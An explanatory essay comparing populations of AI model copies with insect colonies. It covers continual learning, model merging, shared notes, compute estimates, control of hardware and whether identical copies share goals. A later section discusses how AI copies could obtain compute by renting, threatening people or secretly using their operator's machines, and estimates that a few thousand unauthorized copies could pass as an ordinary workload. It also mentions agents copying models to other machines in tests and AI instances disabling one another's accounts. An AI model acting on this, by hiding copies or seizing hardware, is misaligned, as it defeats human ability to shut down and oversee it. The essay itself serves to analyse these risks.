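Many copies of a model do learn as one in one setting, reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Developers run many copies at once, software scores their attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. All the copies then receive the new weights and try again, each acting on lessons from attempts that other copies made. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* that these updates have to happen periodically so that the copies practice with a recent version.

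A model learns much more slowly than it can be copied. In a 12-hour run, LMSYS raised Kimi K3's score on a math competition from 43.3% to 76.7%.

This cycle normally stops before customers use the model. A frontier model's weights are frozen once a company deploys it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and a chatbot's apparent memory of a user is stored text that it can look up. A copy can learn a new task from examples in its context, but it loses that knowledge by the next conversation, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*. Even if a million deployed copies each make the same mistake and discover the same fix, the model doesn't improve unless someone gathers the records and trains it on them.

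Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and in 2026 many were working on it but had not settled on a method. A main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training can overwrite old skills. According to *Learning, Fast and Slow*, learning in context is quick and takes little compute but usually can't match the gains from changing the weights, while changing the weights risks forgetting. It proposes using both, with the weights changing slowly. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that most of the field treats the problem as one of managing context, which means giving a fixed model better notes.

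*Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if existing techniques for updating weights work at scale, human-level AI may be closer than people expect. It adds that safety research which assumes frozen weights would then have a serious problem. That concern seems right, because an evaluation of a model would be less informative once the model's weights had changed.

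### Merging models that learned different things

Suppose that one copy trains on law for a month and another on chemistry, so that their weights now differ. Could a developer simply add the two together? The simplest method, task arithmetic, does almost exactly that. If W₀ is the original model and W₁ to Wₙ are the specialists trained from it, each specialist's change is ΔWᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀, and the merged model is

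W = W₀ + λ(ΔW₁ + … + ΔWₙ)

where λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. The trouble is that specialists may need opposite changes. If training on law raised a particular weight by 0.3 and training on chemistry lowered it by 0.3, the sum leaves it where it started and both skills may suffer.

The economist Robin Hanson described a similar difficulty before there were language models to merge. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), he responded to Carl Shulman's argument that emulations, software copies of human brains, would form tightly united groups. Hanson mostly discussed whether such copies would keep the same values, but he also argued that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all the adaptations. A group that insists on a single common version would then have to use the copy that is best on average, which may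 be much worse at each task than the specialist for that task.

Tests on language models partly support Hanson. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four open models, using 12 versions of each that other people had trained further for various purposes, merged in groups of up to 12. Only task arithmetic reliably produced a model that beat the original and every version in the merge, and it did so by less than 1% on average. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) found that simple averaging gets sharply worse as specialist models train past their best point, which fits Hanson's idea that deeper adaptation makes merging harder. However, methods that discard many of the training changes before merging did best with those longer-trained specialists, so the difficulty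 depends at least partly on the merging method.

Merging works better when the specialists are prepared for it. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapted five specialists, in math, code, safety, languages and following instructions, so that their changes would clash less. In two model families, the merged models scored on average 102.9% and 104.6% of what the specialists scored in their own fields. In one family, the merged model beat every specialist in that specialist's own field.

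Large developers have mostly taken another route, which is to have the specialists teach a single student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as math, coding and work as an agent, and then combining them this way:

1. The student writes its own answer to a problem.
2. At each token, the expert for that subject supplies the probabilities that it would have given to the possible next tokens.
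3. Training nudges the student's probabilities p toward the expert's probabilities q by reducing the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens. This penalizes the student most for favoring tokens that the expert considers unlikely.

When expert models correct a student model's own answers, the student learns from its own mistakes, which it wouldn't if it only imitated the experts' finished answers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the method to combine 12 specialists into one model. The experts can't have drifted too far from the student, though, because *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that a student has trouble using a teacher's corrections where the two favor different next words. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes first merging the weights of five specialists and then having them teach the merged model, which is possible because all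 five came from the same original model.

Hanson was right that merging wouldn't be easy, but the penalty he expected for using a common version now looks smaller. By 2026, developers could build one model with most of the skills of a dozen specialists with another round of training, and they could measure the result because the specialties had tests. What a copy learns over months of work inside one company would be harder to merge, since nobody has a test for most of it. A developer can also keep the specialists separate and send each job to the right one, somewhat as ant colonies do with workers in different roles.

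### Shared notes

Copies can write down what they learn for other copies to read, without changing the weights. The agents on Carlini's compiler project handed over to the next session this way, and Anthropic's team of 1,000 shared notes in a database. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists this kind of memory as one of three ways a deployed system can improve with use, along with agents that revise their own instructions and updates to the weights.

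Notes spread fast, and people can read them. They also persist, which can help or hurt. A scent trail to an empty food source fades on its own, while an outdated note stays in the folder until someone corrects or deletes it.

The main limit on sharing information is how much each copy can read. Kimi K3 can hold a million tokens in its context, which is several long novels. But a thousand copies each writing 100 tokens a second produce 100,000 tokens a second, enough to fill that context in 10 seconds. No copy can read everything the team writes, so some copy or some software has to select and summarize. Whatever it leaves out is lost to the others in practice, even if it is still stored somewhere. Adding more copies makes this worse, because there is more to read but each copy's context stays the same size. An ant colony avoids the problem because each worker responds only to the few ants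 and traces she happens to meet.

Notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. One sentence is enough to warn that a certain test fails on Tuesdays, but a model would probably need training to develop good judgment about which bugs are worth chasing.

### Patel's company of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company with AI in every job, including the chief executive's. He assumes future systems that can do nearly anything a person can. The central AI, which he names mega-Sundar after Google's chief executive, constantly sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned. The millions of copies communicate through internal states, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and transfer everything they learn perfectly to the whole firm. Patel gave only a 25% chance that such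 firms will work roughly this way.

An operator can already easily start thousands of copies of a model with the same weights and context, whereas no insect colony can produce a second worker with an experienced forager's memories.

Absorbing what other copies have learned is harder than transmitting it. Copies can share internal states with little loss, but the receiver must still fit them into a limited context and work out what matters. A chief executive who received a perfect recording of every employee's day would know little more than before. Patel acknowledges this to some extent. He mentions summaries and direct changes to the weights as other means of absorption, and suggests in a footnote that copies may do better to keep communicating in tokens because having to compress a thought brings out the insight. Both points are hard to reconcile with his claim that every bit of know-how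 is passed on and duly considered.

Pooling experience in the weights has no such reading limit, because a model doesn't need to hold its training data in its context. It is the best mechanism for what Patel describes, and it already works with very many copies in reinforcement learning. But it works on tasks that software can score, in rounds that take hours or days, and mostly before deployment. Patel seems to take this limit seriously, since *Are we in a continual learning overhang* reports that the lack of continual learning was the first reason he gave for expecting human-level AI later than many people at the leading labs do.

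His picture therefore describes training better than it describes a deployed team, at least in 2026. The two differ mostly because of method and company policy. Moving the weights takes seconds, so if developers find a safe way to train continually on deployed copies' work, a population of copies could learn from all its members every day, which no ant colony or human company can do.

Deployed copies can exchange messages and leave notes without the developer's help if they have a shared channel. But to turn what they learn into lasting skill, they depend on the developer to collect their records and run the training that changes the weights, unless some copies have access to the weights and enough hardware to do it themselves.

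## How new members are made and what limits their number

An ant colony has to raise every worker from an egg, and in most species a single queen starts the colony alone. Once developers have trained an AI model, they can run copies of it without raising each one. The number of copies is limited by the hardware and the people who control it, rather than by a queen.

### From one queen to a full colony

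A young queen of the red imported fire ant mates in the air, lands, breaks off her wings and digs a small chamber. She seals herself in and eats nothing for about a month. She feeds her first larvae from her body fat and her flight muscles, which she no longer needs. The larvae grow into perhaps two dozen unusually small workers, which open the nest and start to forage. From then on the workers raise the young. An egg takes roughly three to five weeks to become an adult worker.

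Most attempts to found an ant colony fail. Birds, dragonflies and other ants kill many queens before they can dig a nest, and others starve or die of fungal infections. In Brazil, only about 1 in 40 young nests of the leafcutter ant *Atta sexdens* survives its first three months.

A fire ant queen who survives this stage can lay more than 1,000 eggs a day once mature, and a honeybee queen lays 1,500 to 2,000 at the height of the season. A leafcutter queen who produced 200 million offspring over 20 years would average about 27,000 a day, or one every three seconds.

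Even so, the colony stops growing when workers die as fast as new ones emerge. If *b* new adults emerge each day and a worker lives *L* days on average, the number of workers levels off at

N = b × L

A honeybee colony that gains 1,500 workers a day, each living about 40 days in summer, can hold about 60,000 workers. Most hives are smaller because some brood dies and the queen lays less for much of the year. Fire ant colonies grow along an S-shaped curve, reaching half their final size after about three years and leveling off at around 220,000 workers after four to six.

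Raising workers also takes food. Each honeybee requires honey and very roughly 150 milligrams of pollen to rear, and that pollen weighs more than an adult worker. A hive that raises 150,000 workers in a year needs over 20 kilograms of pollen. Existing workers collect it, so as a young colony gains foragers, it can feed more larvae. When food runs short, workers rear fewer larvae and may eat some of the brood.

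Having one queen makes nestmates close relatives, which helps to align their interests, but it also makes the colony depend on her for new members. Some species avoid this dependence. Some fire ant colonies have dozens of queens or more, though each lays fewer eggs than a lone queen would. Pharaoh ants and Argentine ants can skip the dangerous solitary stage by budding, in which queens walk to a new site with workers and brood. Clonal raider ants have no queens. Their workers lay unfertilized eggs that develop into daughters genetically almost identical to their mothers.

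Cloning is as close as ants come to copying a member, but it copies only the genes. A cloned ant still begins as an egg and needs weeks of feeding.

### Starting and stopping a copy

Nearly all the slow work of making copies of an AI model is in training, before the first copy exists. An operator then loads the weights onto chips, which takes seconds or minutes. The loaded model can serve many conversations at once because the chips apply the same weights to a whole batch of them together. Each conversation adds its own attention cache, which grows as the text gets longer. The operator can start another copy on a loaded model just by sending it text.

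A new copy of a model has the model's full skill from its first token. Stopping a copy is as quick as starting one and frees its memory for another, whereas a colony that loses a worker also loses the food used to raise her.

A copy of an AI model costs little to start, but running it costs money for as long as it works. Dwarkesh Patel writes that once a company has one top AI engineer, an additional copy costs pennies, which is fair for the cost of starting it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 to do a software task that takes a person an hour.

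The chips can also handle only a limited number of conversations at once. Long contexts fill their fast memory with cache, and SemiAnalysis describes how operators then have to move some of it to slower memory or disk. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) shows that as a system takes on more agents, its total output rises but each agent gets its text more slowly. The maximum number of copies therefore depends on how slowly the operator is willing to let each one run.

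### How many copies the hardware can run

The basic calculation is a division:

copies = available computing power ÷ computing power per copy

The second number comes from a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware. The benchmark replays recorded coding jobs to measure how many agents a system can run at once at a given speed. Each simulated agent works through its jobs one after another, typically pausing for about a second when it uses a tool, according to the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

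The chipmaker NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system ran 57.5 agents per chip on this test, or 61,400 per megawatt of chip power. The older H200 ran 1.4 per chip, or 2,600 per megawatt. Both ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, at the slowest speed tier, which NVIDIA gives as 30 tokens a second and Artificial Analysis as 20. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since NVIDIA set up the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200.

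For the first number, OpenAI is the best-documented case. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, a figure the company disclosed and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports.
- Half of that power reached the AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because of servers, networking and cooling.
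- Half of the computing power ran models, and the other half went to research and training. This is Epoch AI's rough split for 2025.
- All the chips were of one type and ran at the power that the first two assumptions allow.
- They ran only agents, on a model as demanding as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the slowest tier.

The first three assumptions leave 1,900 × ½ × ½ = 475 megawatts, and so

475 × 61,400 ≈ 29 million copies on GB300 chips

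475 × 2,600 ≈ 1.2 million copies on H200 chips

A count of chips gives a similar lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware equaled about 1.7 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H200. At 1.4 copies per chip, half of them would run 1.2 million copies.

The actual fleet was a mix of generations, so on these assumptions the number of copies lies between the two estimates. This is a maximum, because OpenAI needs much of the same hardware to serve around a billion users. A model larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro or a faster speed would allow fewer copies.

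### From copies to workers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates how many copies of an AI could run on the computing power used to train it. It assumes that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train, and need 10^14 operations a second to run. The operations used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. They could instead run several hundred million copies for one year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

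Models of the mid-2020s took far less computation to train than Karnofsky assumed. Training Grok 4, the largest known run in one of Epoch AI's summaries, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a two-thousandth of his figure. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. By Karnofsky's method, the computation used to train Grok 4 could run about 1 to 5 million copies of a model like GPT-5 for a year, if each copy produces 30 tokens a second and uses the chips as efficiently as training did. His estimate of hundreds of millions assumes a far larger training run than anyone had carried out when he wrote.

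A copy is also not the same as a worker. It may write faster than a person thinks, run all night, or need ten times as many words to reach the same result. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's workforce shows how much this matters. It starts from about 19 trillion tokens a day, the amount that OpenAI's models were probably producing in late 2025, and converts them in two ways:

- A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing by that gives about 80 million workers.
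- On software tasks with known human completion times, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for the equivalent of a human workday. Dividing by that gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combines the two and estimates 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which compares the chips with the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. These estimates cover only tasks that the models can do, so 7 million digital workers couldn't replace the same number of employees.

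*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world. The agreement is a coincidence. The blog assumes the equivalent of 6 million H200 chips worldwide, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025. With Epoch AI's count, the blog's method would give about 18 million digital employees. The blog also allots each one 100 tokens a second, several times the speed in the slowest benchmark tier.

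Forecasts for 2027 include more copies and faster ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it. The *Compute Forecast* from the scenario project AI 2027 projects that a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power.

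| Estimate | Hardware | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One developer, around 2036 | Several hundred million | Copies with human-level skill, for a year |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI, late 2025 | 7 million | Human workdays on tasks AI can do |
| 01.me | World, early 2026 | 6.8 million | Agents writing 100 tokens a second |
| Amodei | One developer, around 2027 | Millions | Instances at 10–100 times human speed |
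| AI 2027 | One developer, end of 2027 | 1 million | Copies at 50 times human speed |

The numbers in the table aren't directly comparable. A million copies at 50 times human speed could do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, if they never had to wait for anything. Amodei notes that such copies may have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

### How fast the population grows

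Hardware capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, according to summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The first figure is higher because it also takes in memory and the links between chips. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. A young fire ant colony grows faster, doubling about every three months as it goes from two dozen workers to 110,000 in three years. It then stops growing and has to send out new queens, nearly all of which die.

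Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, found much faster growth by holding quality fixed. They estimate that the quality-adjusted output of AI models in the United States grew about 39-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Each year, spending on computing power grew about 2.4-fold and a dollar bought about 16 times as much output of the same quality, which multiply to roughly 39. The population could have grown at something like that rate if developers had kept using models of the same ability, but they mostly moved to more capable models that need more computing power, which used up part of the gain. Korinek and McKelvey also caution that the adjustment relies on benchmark scores, which may not reflect what the output is worth.

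The blog's long-range projection of 72 billion digital employees by 2035 is less trustworthy. It includes a 60-fold increase in chips and a 52-fold gain in model efficiency, but those two factors would turn 6.8 million digital employees into only about 21 billion. The rest must come from improvements that the blog's table leaves out.

The number of copies of one model can grow far faster than the supply of hardware. When a company releases a new model, it can load the model onto chips that were running the old one or chips that were used for training. Within days, the new model can go from no copies to millions and the old one can disappear, whereas an insect colony never replaces all its workers at once.

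### Who controls the supply

An insect colony's workers turn food into more workers on their own, but AI copies can't turn their work into the chips that more copies would need, because people design the chips, build the factories, own the data centers and sell the electricity. Computing power was scarce in 2026. Epoch AI reported that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power from xAI, a competitor.

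According to the blog 01.me, the tightest supply limit is advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its fast memory. Memory is next, with the three main makers sold out through 2026. If half the world's supply of each resource went to digital employees, the blog estimates that packaging would support about 75 million of them, memory 150 million and electricity 2.6 billion. These totals assume about two agents per chip, far fewer than a GB300 ran in the benchmark, so the order is more informative than the numbers. Electricity can still delay a particular project, since the blog puts the wait for a grid connection at seven years.

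Better chips keep raising the limit on the number of copies. According to early figures in NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, the company's next generation will deliver up to 30 times the throughput of a GB300 per megawatt, though the figures were awaiting outside review. Money could become the tighter constraint. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five large cloud companies were on course to spend more on building than their operations brought in. Epoch AI argues that the leading labs can outgrow the rest of the industry for only a few more years. After that, quadrupling their computing power every year would require the whole industry's spending to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI sharply accelerates economic growth.

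Five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. A few companies could stop most of the world's copies by shutting down their own machines. They have less control over the copies of an open model, because anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run it.

### Could copies get computing power themselves?

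Karnofsky replies that AI systems wouldn't need to own a chip factory. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that they want to overpower humanity, and says they could get hardware by earning money and renting servers, persuading or threatening people into providing it, or secretly using the machines of the company that runs them.

Competition from authorized copies would take away most of the profit that unauthorized copies could spend on running more copies. If a software task costs $1 to $10 in computing power and an engineer would charge $50 to $100, an unauthorized copy could undercut the engineer, but a customer could also hire a copy of the same model from its developer at close to the cost of running it. Unauthorized copies could avoid this competition if they had a better model than the public could buy or made money in some other way, such as fraud. They would also need accounts,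 customers and a supplier with chips to spare, at a time when large companies were struggling to find enough.

Taking computing power is harder to dismiss, because a large population needs only a small share of existing hardware. At the GB300's rate, a million copies of a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro need about 16 megawatts for the chips, or around 33 megawatts including the rest of the data center. That is less than 2% of the power capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A single rack of 72 chips could run about 4,000 copies. Hiding a million unauthorized copies would mean concealing the load of a sizable data center, but a few thousand might look like an ordinary customer's workload. In controlled tests, some AI agents have copied a model to another machine and started it there, but this is far short of keeping a large population running while people try to shut it down.

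Karnofsky expects people to supply most of the hardware willingly because running AI is profitable, and the evidence from 2026 supports him. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and the company was reportedly set to double its quarterly spending on computing power to about $6 billion in the second. Copies do work, customers pay for it, and the company rents more chips to run more copies. This resembles how foragers feed larvae that become foragers, except that people decide each time whether to continue. They can refuse, as long as they know where the copies are running and are willing to give up the income.

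## Whether members want the same thing

Millions of AI copies form one powerful group only if they work toward the same goals. Workers in an insect colony mostly do, because they are relatives, a single queen does most of the breeding, and nestmates stop many of the workers who try to breed themselves. Two copies of a model are more alike than any two sister ants, but some insects give reason to doubt that this similarity would make the copies more loyal.

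### Why workers serve the colony

Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, so a worker who has none and raises her mother's instead is a puzzle. In 1964, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how such behavior can evolve. A worker's relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene that makes her help them can spread through their offspring instead of hers. It spreads when

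r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring her relative has because of the help, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much likelier than chance they are to share a gene by descent. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. Suppose that helping costs one offspring and gives the relative two more, so that c = 1 and b = 2:

- Between full sister ants, r = 3/4 and r × b = 1.5. This is more than 1, so helping spreads.
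- Between a worker and her brother, r = 1/4 and r × b = 0.5, so helping dies out.
- Between clones, r = 1 and r × b = 2, so helping spreads easily.

With these numbers, selection neither favors nor opposes helping when relatedness (r) is 1/2. Between clones, where r = 1, helping spreads whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. This is the biological case for expecting identical members to be loyal.

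The figure of 3/4 comes from an oddity of ants, bees and wasps. Males develop from unfertilized eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so a father passes the same genes to all his daughters. Two sisters share that half of their genes completely and share the mother's half with probability 1/2, which gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the queen mates with k males in equal measure, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k, and their average relatedness is

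r = 1/4 + 1/(2k)

A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so her workers are related by only 0.3. Termites inherit genes the way people do, so full siblings are related by 0.5.

Having one queen aligns the workers' interests. Workers who never breed can pass on their genes only through the queen's offspring, so they all gain when the colony raises more young queens and males. A worker who took extra food for herself would do little to pass on her own genes.

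### Policing

Workers' interests are only partly tied to the colony's because workers in many species can lay eggs. These workers don't mate, so their eggs develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's sons or other workers' sons, so selection can favor laying. But a worker who lays eggs does less work, and if all the workers laid eggs, the colony would die.

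Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate where the balance falls in a large colony if nobody interferes. Let e be the number of workers that lay eggs and w the number that only work. For one more worker, the benefit of laying is proportional to (1 − r)/e, because her sons replace less closely related males. The cost is proportional to 2r/w, because the colony loses a worker and raises fewer young. Setting the two equal gives

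share of workers that lay = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

This is 14% for r = 3/4, 33% for r = 1/2 and 54% for r = 0.3, the honeybee's value. It would be zero for r = 1.

In a honeybee colony with a queen, at most one worker in a thousand lays eggs. Workers hold back because other workers destroy their eggs, a behavior biologists call policing. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly die passes on more of her genes by working. Kinship alone can't explain so low a rate, since the formula gives 54%.

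Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee. They measured policing by how much worse worker-laid eggs survived than the queen's, with 100% meaning that none survived. They also used dissections to find what share of workers had active ovaries. Four of the ten species show the pattern:

| Species | Relatedness of workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, with a queen | Workers with active ovaries, without a queen |
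|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94. Workers laid more in species where they were more closely related, the opposite of what kinship alone would produce. Once a colony loses its queen, policing stops, and workers then lay less in species where they are more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

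Ten species are a small sample, and those with closely related workers also tended to have weaker policing, so the effects of kinship and policing are hard to separate. Other biologists read the evidence differently. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* defends the importance of close kinship. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* objects that researchers have neglected another reason for policing, which is that a colony loses work when its workers breed. Wenseleers and Ratnieks think that high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve, but they claim that sanctions are now the main thing that keeps workers from breeding.

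Adult workers also control which larvae become queens. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, about half of all female honeybee larvae would become queens if they could control their own development. Only about one in 10,000 does, because the adults give the rest too little food. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults can't use food to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of the females become queens, far more than the colony needs, and the workers kill the surplus.

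Some insects get around these controls. In another stingless bee, females in worker-sized cells can develop into dwarf queens. Dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens that colonies rear but head only 22% of colonies. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their mother, which stops her from policing their eggs.

### Clones that kill and clones that cheat

If conflict arises because relatedness is less than 1, a colony of clones should have no conflict. *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure* (Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues, 2013) reports an average relatedness of 0.99 within clonal raider ant colonies on Okinawa. No colony contained more than one clonal line, and the ants recognized and rejected foreign workers.

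The same ants kill some of their own nestmates. *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues, 2013) describes groups of workers dragging an ant out of the nest, pinning her down with her legs spread, and biting and stinging her for hours or days. The researchers dissected 201 victims, and in the eight colonies where they compared genes, victims and attackers were identical at every marker tested.

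The victims were breeding at the wrong time. A raider ant colony alternates between about 18 days of laying eggs and 16 days of foraging for the larvae. Larvae normally shut down the workers' ovaries, which keeps the ants' breeding synchronized. About 85% of the attacks happened in the foraging phase, when the victims' ovaries were as developed as those of normal layers in the laying phase. The victims had apparently failed to respond to the larvae. If many ants did this, the cycle would collapse.

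Teseo and colleagues estimate that between 0.09% and 0.9% of ants are attacked, too many for new mutations to be a likely cause. They suspect that the victims differ in which genes are active. They compare the victims to cancer cells, which the immune system kills even though they can carry nearly the same genes as the rest of the body. So identical members can still need policing, because one may malfunction even when it has nothing to gain.

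The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* also reproduces by cloning and has no queens. Young workers lay a few eggs each and take on other work as they age. But the species includes a line of cheaters that enter other colonies and live off their work. In theory, such lines soon die out, yet *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'* (Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues, 2011) estimates that this one has lasted 200 to 9,200 generations.

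*Colony introduction assays to study nestmate discrimination of the ant Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes experiments in which researchers introduced marked cheaters to host colonies and filmed the results. The hosts attacked the cheaters as they would any stranger, and only 6.7% got in. A cheater line that persists despite so few successful entries must do very well in the colonies it enters.

A clone of the Cape honeybee, from South Africa, has done far more damage. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating, and since 1990 the descendants of one such worker have been invading hives of a neighboring subspecies. An invader develops a queen-like scent and starts laying eggs. The host colony loses its queen and eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) reports that beekeepers lose thousands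 of colonies a year to these parasites, and that the clone has spread over about 275,000 square kilometers.

Host bees can recognize the clone and get better at it. When Neumann and Pirk put young bees from the clone into four hives, about 20% of them died or disappeared per day. When they repeated the test with new bees in the same hives, the figure rose to 39%. For unrelated bees of the hosts' own subspecies, the figure rose from 14% to 21%, an increase that could be due to chance.

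The cheating ants and parasitic bees are clones of one another but not of their hosts, so they aren't evidence that clones betray their own copies. But the Cape bees are nearly identical to one another and still ruin the colonies they live in, so we can't tell whom a group's members will be loyal to from how alike they are.

### Ants that cooperate with strangers

Argentine ants cooperate over enormous distances with almost no kinship between them. They move freely between nests, and a group of nests that accept one another's ants is called a supercolony. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, describe the relatedness between nestmates as effectively zero. In Hamilton's rule, zero relatedness (r) would make r × b zero, however large the benefit (b).

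Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, studied Argentine ants in southern Europe, where people had accidentally introduced them. According to Science News' *European Union for Ants*, the researchers staged more than 1,000 encounters between ants from 33 places along the coast. Most ended peacefully, even between ants from distant nests. The peaceful ants belonged to a supercolony that stretched for 3,700 miles. Scientific American's *Ant Supercolony Spans Thousands of Miles* reports that they always fought ants from a smaller supercolony in Catalonia, often to the death. Helanterä (2022), in *Supercolonies of ants*, notes that some invasive supercolonies span oceans.

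An ant can't measure kinship, so she relies on smell. *The scent of supercolonies* (Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues, 2009) identified chemicals that Argentine ants use to tell colony members from outsiders, synthesized them and tested how ants responded. In a species that lives in small families, a familiar smell is good evidence of kinship. In a supercolony, ants respond the same way to vast numbers of others that are hardly related to them. Researchers have suggested that the Californian population descends from a few ants, which would explain why ants from widely separated nests treat one another as nestmates.

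Supercolonies puzzle biologists because kinship no longer protects them against workers or queens that exploit the rest. Pedersen and colleagues propose that competition between supercolonies limits this exploitation, since those with many selfish mutants can lose and disappear. This process is slow, and in the meantime a shared mark of membership keeps a huge group together whether or not its members' interests match.

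### Same weights, different goals

Like clones, copies of a model have identical dispositions, because their weights are identical. But their goals can differ because their contexts differ. Suppose a company asks one copy to negotiate the purchase of a warehouse, and the seller uses another copy. Both are disposed to get the best price for their client, so the buyer's copy tries to lower the price and the seller's copy tries to raise it.

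Anthropic's three instances, which disabled one another's accounts, had the same sort of conflict because each had its own translation to finish. Ants of one colony don't have this kind of conflict, because no one can make a worker serve a different colony by giving her new instructions.

Hamilton's rule describes how a gene for helping spreads over generations, as relatives who receive help pass it on. If one AI copy abandons its task to rescue another, the next copy that the operator starts will have the same weights either way. Selection for helping kin hasn't shaped the copies' behavior, so putting r = 1 into the rule doesn't make them altruists.

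Training could still produce something like kin altruism. If developers reward a whole team of copies for the team's result, training will tend to strengthen whatever makes the copies help one another. But a model trained in mixed teams could learn to help any teammate, not just its own copies, and one trained in competitive games against itself could learn to beat them.

Policing in most insect societies holds back workers whose genetic interests differ from their nestmates', and it can also stop a selfish mutation from spreading. AI copies should have less trouble than ants in this respect, because fixed weights don't mutate. If the weights include a disposition to cooperate with other copies, every copy has it from the start.

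But the copies can still have the raider ants' problem. A copy with the right weights can go wrong because of something in its context, such as a misleading document or a misunderstood instruction. Nobody knows how often this happens in general, and the rate surely varies with the task, but at 0.1%, a population of a million would include a thousand such copies. Someone could also secretly add a modified model to a team, where it would resemble the cheating line in *Pristomyrmex*. An operator can detect a modified model by checking its weights file, but this check won't detect a copy that has gone wrong because of its context, since its weights are unchanged.

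### Shulman's superorganisms

The idea that copies of one mind would form an unusually united group is older than today's AI. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied it to emulated human brains that could do almost any mental work. By a superorganism, he meant a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argued that such groups would come to dominate:

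1. An emulation is software, so its owner can save its state, copy it and delete it.
2. A group whose members accept deletion can get more done. It can save a worker's state when he is rested and focused, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. It can also try out teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best results.
3. Such a group can also trust its members. It can test a saved state thoroughly for loyalty, and every copy will start with the motives that passed the test. Deleting each copy after a limited time prevents its values from drifting.
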